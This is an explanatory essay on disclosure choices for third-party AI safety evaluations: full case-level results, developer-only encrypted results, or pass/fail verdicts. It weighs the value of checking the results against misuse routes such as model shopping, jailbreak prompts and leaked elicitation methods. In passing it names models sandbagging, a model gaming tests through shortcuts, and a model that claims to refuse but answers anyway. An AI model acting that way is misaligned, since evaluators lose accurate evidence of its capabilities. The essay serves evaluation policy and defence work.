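# How much of a third-party AI safety evaluation should be published: full results, developer-only results, or pass/fail

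## What does an outside safety evaluation produce, and who might see it?

A third-party safety evaluation is a test of an AI model by an organisation outside the company that built it. The evaluator gives the model questions or tasks, grades the answers, and writes a report on what the grades suggest. The report might cover whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, or whether its protections hold when someone tries to get that help. No law requires such tests, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), though on 29 September 2026 executives of six AI companies signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Evaluators told NPR that no standard governs what their reports include.

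Someone has to decide how much of each evaluation to publish. The evaluator could publish the result of every question, publish only a pass or fail, or encrypt the detailed results so that only the company that asked for the test can look them up.

### From commission to report

An evaluation starts when the commissioning developer, the AI company that asks for it, gives the evaluator a way to query a model, usually before release. *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a typical arrangement from the summer of 2026, when SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology knowledge and capabilities, evaluated what was then OpenAI's newest flagship. OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block hazardous biology queries, and SecureBio tested both the version intended for launch and a "railfree" variant, which has no filters and has not learned to refuse. The AI Security Institute,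 the UK government's testing body, considers this kind of variant essential. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, it also asks for the ability to switch safeguards on and off and to give the model extra training.

Outside evaluators have limited time with a model. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, from 2 to 9 April 2026. NPR reports that for the later Astra model, OpenAI agreed to five business days but SecureBio got four, so it cut the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

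The evaluator then runs its cases. A case is one test item, consisting of a question or task, the model's output and the grade. Some cases are short questions. Others have the model work as an agent, using tools over many steps. In a "capture the flag" task, for example, the model has to find an item hidden on a target computer, so a program can check whether it succeeded. Each run produces a transcript of what the model wrote and did. The result depends heavily on the setup, including the software around the model (the "harness") and the computing budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK test of hacking ability in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the larger budget, so even the higher score was a lower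 bound on the model's ability.

Human experts grade the outputs, or a second AI model grades them using an expert's marking scheme. Some grading errors can be found only by reading the transcripts, not from the score alone. For example, the nonprofit METR estimates the longest task a model can complete at a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

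The evaluator combines the grades into an aggregate score over many cases. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on one of SecureBio's tests of specialist knowledge, about nine points above GPT-5.5, and it beat every human expert on all four knowledge tests. Any such percentage has some statistical uncertainty. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI Safety Institute on the website of the country's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, the range one would expect if the evaluator repeated the test with similar questions, is 74% to 89%.

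Next, the evaluator or the developer compares the result with a threshold. The AI Security Institute wants to define in advance which results would count as crossing one, but thresholds are often written descriptions rather than numbers. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A test score alone can't show whether a model meets that description, and OpenAI combined automated tests with expert assessment to decide.

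*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, treats the analysis of test results as a distinct part of the assessment. Results need interpreting because a score contains no information about who will use the model. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that the same model can pose very different risks in the hands of a novice, a trained expert, or a state programme that already has some of the materials and equipment. The AI Security Institute, writing before February 2025, thought the science too young for evaluations to certify a system as safe. That still seems to be true. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the industry group AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR in September 2026 that it is hard to say at any given time whether the evaluations are sufficient. A "pass" should therefore not be read as certification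 that a model is safe.

### Capability tests and safeguard tests

GPT-5.6 Sol went through two kinds of test, one where a low score is reassuring and one where a high score is. The first kind, a capability evaluation, measures what a model can do if it tries, here mostly in dangerous domains. A low score suggests that the model would be of little use to someone planning harm.

A safeguard evaluation measures whether refusals, filters and other protections stop harmful use. After the model's limited release, SecureBio sent it a mix of harmless and high-risk biology prompts. The model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, compared with over 90% for the best models, and responded correctly to 99% of the safe ones. A high refusal rate on high-risk prompts is a good result, as long as the model still answers ordinary questions. Under developers' own safety frameworks, capability testing usually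 comes first, as the Frontier Model Forum describes, and crossing a capability threshold triggers the work on safeguards.

If a grader marks a refusal as unsolved in a capability evaluation, the score may understate what the model can do. On one of SecureBio's tasks, the railfree variant set a new record, while the launch version refused the task. A report that gave only the launch version's result would have missed this capability. Scores also fall when test items are impossible to solve or when a model underperforms on purpose, which is called "sandbagging". OpenAI therefore wants reports to state how many cases refusals invalidated and how the evaluator checked for the other distortions. Without those checks, a low capability score is weak evidence of safety.

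*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a post from the research organisation FAR.AI, sets separate thresholds for a model's accuracy on dangerous knowledge (60%) and its compliance, the rate at which it goes along with harmful requests (20%). The post calls both figures arbitrary, but separating them is still useful because a model that has dangerous knowledge and refuses harmful requests needs a different remedy from one that lacks the knowledge and complies. From a single verdict covering both measurements, a reader could not tell which one it was about.

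### Who wants what from the results

The developer that commissions an evaluation has the most practical use for detailed results, because it can use a list of successful attacks to decide what to fix. The AI Security Institute cites this as one way outside testing improves safety. The developer also has a product to sell, so it would like the headline result to be favorable. The evaluator already has the full results. It wants people to believe its findings. It also wants to reuse its test on the next model, and revealing more of the test makes that harder.

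Governments want to know what models can do early enough to prepare, and some can combine the results with secret intelligence about who might misuse a model. Other researchers want to repeat the test, compare methods and catch errors. The public mostly wants to know whether to believe a company that calls its model safe. Few people would read a hundred graded transcripts, but they rely on journalists and academics who might.

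Anything published for academics also reaches would-be attackers, who could use detailed results to find out which model helps with what. This is why ISED, which defaults to maximum transparency, still varies disclosure by audience. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments get more detail under controls, and developers may get the specific vulnerabilities.

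### Three different secrets

People discussing secrecy in AI testing tend to conflate the test questions, the model weights and the results, though a different party controls each.

The evaluator usually owns the test questions. It withholds them from the public partly because some contain hazardous material, and from developers to avoid contamination, in which test content reaches a model's training data and makes later scores misleading. The questions have to pass through the developer's systems to reach the model, so the AI Security Institute asks developers for "non-logging guarantees" to protect the integrity of its tests. The developer owns the weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. Because it fears theft, it normally lets the evaluator query the model without handing over the weights. The results do not exist until the two sides bring the questions and model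 together, which may be why their ownership is much less obvious.

An evaluation's test questions and its results can each stay secret while the other is public. An evaluator could report whether a model solved each case without revealing any of the cases. A developer could run a public benchmark and keep the score to itself.

The word "blinded" needs care for the same reason. In "blinded pass/fail reporting", it describes the reader of the result, who sees only the verdict. It does not mean that the evaluator did not know which model it was testing, or that the evaluation was double-blind, with the questions hidden from the developer and the weights hidden from the evaluator.

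### The three modes

The definitions depend on case-level results, meaning the record of which cases the model solved, failed or refused. This record may or may not include the text of the cases.

In *public reporting*, the evaluator publishes the full case-level results, and anyone can read them.

In *lab-private encrypted reporting*, the evaluator encrypts the case-level results, and only the commissioning developer can query them. The definition does not specify whether the evaluator also publishes an aggregate score.

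In *blinded pass/fail reporting*, readers learn only whether the model passed, without seeing the test cases or scores. A separate agreement determines whether the developer gets more information than other readers.

No published standard seems to define these three modes together, so the names are best read as labels for design options. The closest match is the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which sorts information from biology tests into three tiers. High-level findings, including accuracy on benchmarks, go to the public. Detailed analysis goes to trusted networks of researchers, governments and other developers. Specific vulnerabilities and private datasets stay with the few parties who need them. Unlike the modes, all three tiers normally apply to a single evaluation, and the tier for many items can change with the result. For example,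 a general finding that would usually be public may become too sensitive to publish if it confirms a specific new threat.

### Two models that both score 40

An invented example shows how much the modes differ. Suppose a capability evaluation has 100 cases, ten in each of ten numbered categories, and the evaluator fails any model that solves 50 or more. Models A and B both solve 40 and pass, but A solves four cases in every category, while B solves all ten in categories 1 to 4 and none in categories 5 to 10.

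| Mode | What the public sees | What the commissioning developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | A solved four cases in each category; B solved everything in categories 1–4 and nothing else | The same |
| Lab-private encrypted reporting | No case-level results for either model; perhaps the score of 40 for each | Through queries, which cases each model solved |
| Blinded pass/fail reporting | "Pass" for A and "pass" for B | The same verdicts, unless it has a separate agreement |

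Under blinded pass/fail reporting a reader cannot even tell that the scores were 40. They could have been anything from 0 to 49.

Whether the difference between A and B matters depends on what the categories represent. If the ten cases in a category are the ten steps of one harmful project, B is far more dangerous, because it can finish four projects and A can't finish any. If each solved case is useful to an attacker by itself, the two models are about equally worrying. The evaluator can't detect this pattern with a threshold on the total, but could have failed B by adding a rule, such as failing any model that solves eight or more cases in one category.

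The pattern also makes the score less certain. The Wilson interval, a standard formula that reproduces the Canadian interval, gives a range of about 31% to 50% for a score of 40 out of 100, with the upper end just under the fail line. That calculation assumes 100 independent cases, but B's cases are clearly not independent, because all ten in a category have the same result. If we count categories instead, B succeeded in four out of ten, and the range widens to roughly 17% to 69%. A fresh test with ten new categories could easily put B over the fail line, which a reader could not work out from the score alone.

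In practice, the developer may not see the pattern either. According to its published principles, SecureBio reports performance as overall summary statistics so that developers cannot pinpoint particular tasks and tune their models to them. This practice matches none of the three modes. For models A and B, the developer would receive two scores of 40, and only the evaluator would know that the models had almost nothing else in common.

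## What can outsiders check when every case is published?

Public reporting would let any reader see how models A and B differ. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) urged researchers to publish every system's result on every test case, because a single score doesn't show where a system fails. Their main example is a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It was wrong about darker-skinned women 34.5% of the time, but about lighter-skinned men only 0.8% of the time. The score also depends on which faces the testers pick. If they had used only lighter-skinned faces, the same program would have scored higher.

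Burnell and colleagues want researchers to publish the result on each case, along with information about the cases, such as their labels. They cite a 2018 analysis that found full results in only 4% of papers from leading AI venues. They suggest that one reason is that researchers fear others will find flaws in their systems. They allow exceptions for reasons such as privacy, but they do not discuss results that could help someone cause harm.

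That possibility makes it important to separate the grades from the text of the cases in a test of dangerous capabilities. Outsiders can do some checks with the grades alone but need the text for others. The table lists the minimum they would need for each check.

| Check | What the outsider needs |
|---|---|
| Recompute the score and its uncertainty | The grade for every case and run, and which cases are related |
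| Compare two models case by case | Grades for both models under the same case numbers |
| See uneven performance | Grades and a category label for each case |
| Separate refusals from inability | A refusal mark for each case, and preferably the output |
| Find wrong answer keys and faulty graders | The question, the answer key or grading rules, and the output |

### Wrong answer keys and faulty graders

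In a capability evaluation, a wrong answer key can make a model look safer than it is by marking correct answers wrong. Two audits in 2026 found many errors in prominent tests of coding and mathematics. These are not safety tests in the sense used here, but safety tests can contain the same kinds of errors.

SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model reads a problem description and changes the code, and tests it cannot see determine whether the change works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every issue they raised.

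The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one problem's tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't request. A further 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

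The 59.4% error rate covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because its model struggled with them. That is 82 flawed problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and there may be more among the problems nobody audited. If no fair solution could pass those 82, the highest score a model could fairly get would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that progress in AI coding was slowing down, when the models were running out of problems they could fairly solve.

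Anyone could have examined these cases, since the problems, tests and reference solutions are all public. OpenAI also had the results of o3's 64 runs, which it used to decide where to look. An outsider could have generated similar results by paying to run a model many times, and published case-level results would have saved that expense. Publication lets everyone else check OpenAI's audit by opening the problems it cites, though OpenAI did not need publication to do the audit. Publication also has a drawback, because published problems can end up in training data, and OpenAI found signs of this contamination in every frontier model it tested.

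OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. It used an automated pipeline to review task information, models' attempts and records of their failures for the 731 public tasks. OpenAI could not have done this review with only a list of solved and failed cases.

FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, is almost entirely private. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then went through the set. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the corrected version, which came out on 12 June. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set, so the set must have had 350 problems.

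Epoch had access to all of these cases. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to a subset. Everyone else can see twelve problems and read logs of models' attempts at them. Private access was enough for Epoch to find the errors, but outsiders could not have noticed that two in five problems were faulty, and they still cannot check most of the corrections. If Epoch had not chosen to look for errors and publish an embarrassing figure, readers would have gone on trusting the old scores.

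So a competent person can find errors without publication if they have private access and a reason to look. Publication lets outsiders look for errors themselves instead of relying on the test's owner to do it.

### Refusals and inability

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) calls for results both with and without safeguards, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. Both results affect how a company can release the model. If a model has dangerous capabilities but reliably refuses to use them, it may be safe to offer through the company's own servers, but releasing its weights would be unsafe because users could remove the refusals. A model that lacks the capabilities but rarely refuses may be safe to release either way, though its safeguards need work before a more capable successor arrives.

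Readers can't rely on labels such as "without guardrails" to know which kind of result they are looking at. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had used this label for models that kept refusing during its cybersecurity tests. If a report marks which cases the model refused, readers can see how restricted it was.

Evaluators often leave refused cases out of the score, as SecureBio did in its assessment of GPT-5.5. On its test of practical knowledge about high-concern human pathogens, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and refused almost nothing. Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 scored higher with refusals excluded, but Opus 4 had refused over 90% of the test and GPT-5.4 had refused 35%. Their higher scores are hard to interpret because the questions they answered may have been easier than the ones they refused.

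The correction can be misleading. Suppose model C answers all 100 cases and solves 60, while model D refuses 50 and solves 35 of the other 50. D's corrected score is 70%, compared with 60% for C. But if C solved 38 of the 50 cases that D answered, it scored 76% on the cases they can be compared on, which is better than D's 70%. Outsiders couldn't discover this from the corrected scores and refusal rates, but they could quickly work it out from case-level results, even without the text of the cases.

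Sometimes even marking each case as refused or not is too crude. In SecureBio's test of a multi-step protein design workflow, GPT-5.5 often stated that it could not help and then provided much of the answer as an "alternative". On one task, every run contained a refusal statement, yet the model scored above zero. A table that sorted each run into "solved", "failed" or "refused" would have misdescribed these runs. The behaviour is obvious from the output, and SecureBio published an excerpt with the sensitive parts replaced by general descriptions in brackets.

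### Uneven performance, uncertainty and comparisons

With category labels, outsiders can also decide which cases matter. Burnell and colleagues point out that a simple average over the 200-odd tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, weights a task on understanding sports the same as one on reasoning about causes. A biosecurity expert who thinks one category of a safety test matters far more than the others could look at that category instead of the average.

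The more categories people look at, though, the more likely they are to find a pattern that is only luck. Suppose a model with no special strengths has a 40% chance of solving each case in the earlier test, which had ten categories of ten cases. There is still about a 43% chance that it will solve seven or more cases in at least one category, which might look like a worrying specialism. The chance of eight or more is about 12%, so the extra rule suggested for catching model B would sometimes fail a model through bad luck. Burnell and colleagues recommend choosing the important features in advance where possible and correcting for the number of comparisons. Some readers of public results would surely skip these precautions, but others could use the same data to correct their mistakes.

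Case-level results also let people calculate a score's uncertainty themselves. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% ± 0.3% on its Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions. The ± 0.3% probably reflects how much the score varied when SecureBio repeated the same questions, which it did at least ten times. It seems too small to be the margin ISED recommends, which allows for a fresh set of questions and could be as large as 5.5 percentage points for a test of this length. The first margin could be useful to a reader who cares about these particular questions, and the second to one who cares about virology more generally. A reader with the grade for every question and run could calculate both.

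Publishing every case helps even more when outsiders compare two models. Suppose one model solves 40 of 100 cases and another solves 50 of the same cases. The totals alone are weak evidence that the second model is better. But if the case results show that the second model solved all 40 cases the first did, plus ten more, then it did better on all ten cases where they differ. If the models were equally good, one of them would win all ten only about once in 500 comparisons.

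The totals would also be the same if the second model solved 30 cases that the first failed, and the first solved 20 that the second failed. A gap of ten or more would then occur by chance about one time in five. Whether evaluators judge a new model more dangerous than its predecessor could depend on which of these patterns produced the scores.

Publishing every case also improves comparisons with humans. Burnell and colleagues describe an AI system that outperformed six radiologists overall at breast cancer screening but missed some cancers that all six had detected. For dangerous capabilities, the worrying pattern would be the reverse, in which a model does worse than experts overall but solves the few problems that none of them can.

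Outsiders who compare results from different evaluators also need to know that everyone ran the test the same way. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an older model with published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the same general knowledge test. The scores differ because evaluators used different software to run the test.

### What reporting standards require

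Batzner and colleagues propose a common format for evaluation results, as part of a research collaboration called the EvalEval Coalition. Each record lists the evaluator, the model, the settings and the scoring method. A separate, optional file holds the case-level results, including prompts, outputs, reference answers and grades. For agents, it can also include a full log of the tools they used. The format would suit public reporting well, but it doesn't require publication, so an evaluator could publish the main record and keep the case-level file private.

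The coalition's other scheme, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), helps readers trace a headline number to its source. It identifies every score by a path that runs from a family of benchmarks down to a specific test, a part of that test and a scoring rule. Reuel, Chim and colleagues applied the scheme to about 102,000 published results for AI models in general. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and scoring rule they examined, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in about half of cases. These differences are a good reason to want more than one organisation to report a score, though they don't show that the single-source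 results are wrong.

Chemical and biological evaluations have their own reporting standard. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, list 28 criteria for a good report, and a reviewer can give full, half or no credit for each. Many of them correspond to the checks above:

- The report should state the number of cases, the grading method and how closely graders agreed with one another.
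- It should identify the version of the model and the safeguards that were active during the test.
- It should include a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs and a comparison with human performance, or an explanation of why that comparison would not make sense.
- It should explain which scores would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether the evaluator set those ranges before running the test.

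STREAM requires a report to include only one example case, with an answer and a note on whether the example is typical. The developer may redact major parts of the example, as long as readers can still tell how complex the task is. It may also leave out other sensitive details without losing credit if it confirms that it gave them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party provides a statement about them.

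STREAM covers the quality of reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet the standard even if the evaluation is badly flawed. For example, a report on FrontierMath that followed STREAM would describe how experts had checked the answer key. Readers might find this convincing, but they would have no way to discover that two in five problems contained errors.

If a dataset is too sensitive to release, ISED recommends that the evaluator explain how it created and validated the dataset, and provide enough metadata, and possibly made-up examples, for readers to judge the results. Like the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, ISED's advice keeps attack details from the public, but it also asks evaluators to consider what readers could infer from the information that remains. ISED also recommends disclosing conflicts of interest and how far humans checked any automated grading.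 Those disclosures take little effort and seem unlikely to help anyone misuse a model, so it is hard to see a good reason to leave them out.

### What companies and evaluators have published

In mid-2025, developers' own reports on biological risk were far less informative than these standards require. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed eight companies for Epoch AI. As far as they could tell, four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had not disclosed whether they had run such evaluations. The existing reports often omitted basic facts.

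Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, for instance, described a trial that measured "uplift", meaning how much better people performed with the model's help than with the internet alone. The threshold for significant additional risk was five times the internet-only score of 25%, or 125%. The report did not give the range of possible scores, so readers couldn't tell whether the threshold was reachable.

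Secrecy about hazardous details can explain some omissions, and Ho and Berg accept that the trade-off is difficult. But the range of a scoring scale would not obviously help someone planning an attack. They think the same is true of much of the missing information about how companies got the models to perform and who did the testing. They still judged that Anthropic was largely right to adopt stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4, because the available evidence could not rule out the risk. Poor reporting made it harder to argue either that the model was safe or that it was dangerous.

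Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025) criticises how companies draw conclusions from scores. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. It did not explain how it had reached that view or what result would have changed it. If OpenAI had published every case, readers could have checked every grade but still not known why it considered the total acceptable. STREAM's requirement to say which scores would indicate a dangerous capability is a better remedy.

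Some of Stein-Perlman's other examples concern elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. A Meta model's score on one set of cybersecurity tests rose from 5% to 100% when other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation. The researchers had to run the tests themselves to find this out, because Meta's case-level results would not have shown it. In another example, Google DeepMind recalculated a model's score on a test of AI research skills to allow several attempts, and the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. An outsider could have done a similar recalculation from case-level results that included each attempt.

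In all these examples, developers were reporting on their own models. SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 shows that a third-party evaluator can publish much more, even in biology. For each knowledge test, it describes the subject matter, gives the model's score and refusal rate, and compares the model with human experts. For the protein design workflow, it lists all nine tasks with the tools available and the grading criteria. Three scientists also spent about 22 hours questioning the model, and the assessment quotes some of its replies.

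The assessment includes facts that weaken its own headline findings, and readers can take them into account without seeing any hazardous questions. SecureBio places GPT-5.5 above every expert on a test of very rare biological knowledge, but notes that one expert, who answered only two questions, scored higher. It also says that it did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around the safeguards, so it cannot say how robust they are.

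SecureBio did not publish case-level results, so outsiders cannot check its answer keys or see whether GPT-5.5 failed the same questions as earlier models. A numbered list of grades, without the text of the questions, would let outsiders compare which questions each model failed, but not check the answer keys. Even that list would break SecureBio's policy of reporting only summary statistics, which is meant to stop developers from tuning their models to particular tasks.

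## How could case-by-case results help someone misuse a model?

A list of grades alone would be of little use to an attacker. Knowing that a model solved case 37 doesn't help someone who hasn't seen the question in case 37. The list becomes more dangerous as the evaluator adds the category labels, questions and outputs that outsiders need for many of their checks.

This danger takes two forms. An information hazard is a risk that arises because true information spreads and helps someone cause harm. An attention hazard is a risk that arises because publication points people to a dangerous possibility, even without details. The argument for withholding case-level results draws on both, and runs roughly as follows:

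1. Case-level results contain facts about particular models that a would-be attacker doesn't have and would find slow, expensive or risky to discover.
2. Some of these facts would change what the attacker does, in a way that makes success more likely.
3. The attacker can use the model in question, or one like it.
4. Publication would help attackers more than it would help the people trying to stop them, or those people could get the facts in some other way.

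Therefore, the evaluator should keep those facts out of its public report.

The conclusion applies only to facts that satisfy all four premises. It could justify removing one column from a table but not the others. Which columns to remove depends on how the attacker would use them.

### Choosing a model for each step

Models A and B from the earlier example both solved 40 of 100 cases, but A solved four in each of the ten categories, while B solved everything in categories 1 to 4 and nothing else. Suppose each category is one stage of a harmful project, and its ten cases are problems that might come up at that stage. An attacker who knows only the totals has no reason to prefer either model and will get about 40% of the problems solved with either. An attacker with the category table would use B for the first four stages and A for the other six, and get 64% solved.

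The attacker could also reach 64% without the table by putting every problem to both models. But they would have two answers to each problem, and often only one would be right. This is a minor nuisance if they can check answers quickly, for example by running code, but if a check takes weeks of laboratory work, knowing which model to trust matters a great deal. Results by category therefore seem more sensitive in biology than in much of hacking.

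The table might also discourage an attacker, since neither model solves more than 40% of the problems in the last six stages, or it might show them which stages they need human help with.

This route depends on capability results. The attacker needs the grades and the category labels, but not the text of the cases.

### Finding where safeguards fail

Safeguard results could show an attacker which requests a model is likely to answer. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a refusal test that SecureBio ran on 52 models. The test includes 398 prompts that models should refuse when they come from the general public. A grid in the paper shows whether each model usually refused each of these prompts. The paper doesn't include the full set of prompts, which SecureBio shares only on request.

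One result in the paper shows how an evaluator can report a weakness without revealing what it is. A single theme accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous prompts answered by the four models that refused most reliably, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that theme. Marshall and colleagues identify the theme only by a code. Readers learn that many models share the gap, and developers with access to the test can work on it, but an attacker would have to find the subject by trial and error.

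*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026), from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends nearly the opposite, that developers report how well safeguards perform in each category of biological risk so that people can compare companies. The two positions are compatible if the categories are broad and the results fairly even. But when models answer nearly everything in one category, even a broad label gives an attacker a good place to start.

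Marshall and colleagues also tested "model shopping", in which someone takes a refused question to other models until one answers. The most permissive model alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. So an attacker who knows which model refuses least gains almost nothing from the case-by-case results. Hiding those results would not conceal which model that is, because it is clear from an aggregate ranking. The case-by-case results are a little more informative about the leading closed models, where combining three increased the number of prompts answered by 9.3% over using one alone.

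However, the test measures only whether a model gives a substantive answer, not whether the answer is correct. An attacker wants a model that does both, so safeguard results are more useful to them when combined with capability results. Suppose one evaluator's table shows that B can solve everything in categories 1 to 4, and another evaluator's table shows that B refuses requests in every category except category 4. Someone with both tables knows to use B for category 4, which neither table would have shown alone. An evaluator therefore has to consider what others have already published as well as its own results.

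### Saving trial and error

An attacker could discover many of these facts by experiment, and published results would save them the effort. BioTIER's results summarise about 282,000 responses (542 prompts, 52 models and ten runs of each), but an attacker with one project needs only a small fraction of them, so the saving is smaller than that total suggests. Published results could also lower the attacker's risk of being caught. When a model runs on a company's servers, the company may notice a long series of suspicious requests and close the account, and a table that points to the right model and topic would make the series shorter.

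The evaluator's methods could save an attacker more work than the grades would. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that elicitation techniques could help a bad actor get dangerous capabilities out of similar models, especially if the evaluator needed creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to develop them. Such techniques can make a large difference. On one set of cybersecurity tests, other researchers raised the score from 5% to 100% by improving the elicitation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) counts some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but says that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) raises the same concern even about exchanges between government AI safety institutes, because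 the methods could leak.

In a safeguard evaluation, the equivalent is the text of a successful "jailbreak", a prompt that gets around a model's protections. The disclosure policy in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) distinguishes releases that merely document a weakness from those that materially reduce the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. This distinction is useful for judging any part of a results table. Reporting that the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts documents a weakness, but publishing the prompts that got through would make it easier to exploit. The policy allows public reports to include aggregate results, broad categories of attack, scoring methods and cleaned-up examples. Under the policy, evaluators should consider how severe the weakness is, whether the attack works on other models and at scale, and whether anyone can fix it before publishing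 anything more.

### Learning the evaluator's threat model

A threat model describes who might cause harm, what they already have and which steps they would need to take. Evaluators write cases about the steps that experts consider important or difficult, so the full set of cases could serve as an outline of a harmful project, even if the AI model failed every one. Detailed category labels could reveal part of it.

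*Model evaluation for extreme risks* points out that people could also fine-tune (further train) their own models on the text of the cases to make them better at the dangerous tasks. In both uses the hazard comes from the questions and reference answers, so publishing the questions and hiding only the grades would do little to prevent misuse.

### Drawing attention

Evaluation results could also give people ideas they would not otherwise have had. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* warns that results demonstrating a new offensive technology could encourage investment in weapons programmes. It compares this to the 1940s, when, by one account, the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb was that it could work.

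An evaluation can draw attention to a dangerous capability, which is an attention hazard, even if it publishes no case-level results. A headline saying that a model gives real help with something dangerous is enough, and even a bare "fail" conveys some of the same information. Withholding case-level results would leave most of this hazard in place, although it could keep attention off a particular product. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an earlier index that assessed 57 AI tools for biology and rated 13 of them "Red", for high concern. According to *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, the index does not disclose which tools it assessed. Readers learn roughly how common dangerous tools are, but not which ones to download.

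| Route to misuse | Kind of evaluation | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model for each step | Capability | Grades by category for several models |
| Finding where safeguards fail | Safeguard | Refusals by topic or by type of attack |
| Saving trial and error | Both | Prompts, outputs and settings, and to a lesser extent grades |
| Learning the threat model | Both, but mainly capability | The text of the cases, or detailed labels |
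| Drawing attention | Mainly capability | A headline |

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 brief on biological evaluations is the most detailed published attempt to sort these items. It uses three tiers, which are information for the public, information for trusted networks, and private information for the few parties responsible for protecting against a model's risks. The table below lists all 18 items, and an asterisk marks those whose tier may change with the result.

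| Item | Usual audience | Conditions and details |
|---|---|---|
| Research question | Public | Must not reveal hazardous parts of the threat model |
| Scientific domain | Public | The sub-domain may stay private, depending on the results |
| High-level methods | Public | Includes the type of test and, for benchmarks, one redacted example question |
| Methods for public benchmarks | Public | In full |
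| Participants | Public | Their expertise and their experience with the model |
| Models tested* | Public | Should not draw undue attention to especially vulnerable models |
| Task examples* | Public | Only harmless ones |
| Analysis methods* | Public | Leave out details that specify misuse-relevant capabilities |
| Key findings* | Public | Accuracy, human baseline, and general risk level with and without safeguards |
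| Results on public benchmarks | Public | In full |
| Limitations | Public | For example, low statistical power |
| Full threat models* | Trusted networks | Mostly private for the gravest threats |
| In-depth methods | Trusted networks | Includes sensitive or proprietary materials |
| Detailed analysis of results* | Trusted networks | The public may get a high-level version |
| Model enhancements* | Trusted networks | Experts disagree about publishing these |
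| Specific vulnerabilities* | Private | Wider release possible later |
| Training data | Private | Developers may say what they excluded |
| Private test datasets | Private | Evaluators may sometimes share them with trusted networks |

The brief does not mention a table of grades by case or category. For models A and B, the two scores of 40 would clearly be public as key findings. The category table probably counts as detailed analysis, so it would go to trusted networks. If the test were already public, the table would be too, because the Forum wants evaluators to report results on public benchmarks in full. Full reporting makes sense for the threat model, which readers could already see in the test, but less sense for the results, which are new and could help someone choose which model to misuse.

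"Model enhancements" are elicitation techniques such as extra training and better software around the model. Many experts wanted these to be public, but the Frontier Model Forum found too little agreement to put them in the first tier. It suggests publishing the effort involved instead, such as hours spent. This seems a good compromise, since the hours help readers judge whether a low score means anything and don't help anyone reproduce the technique.

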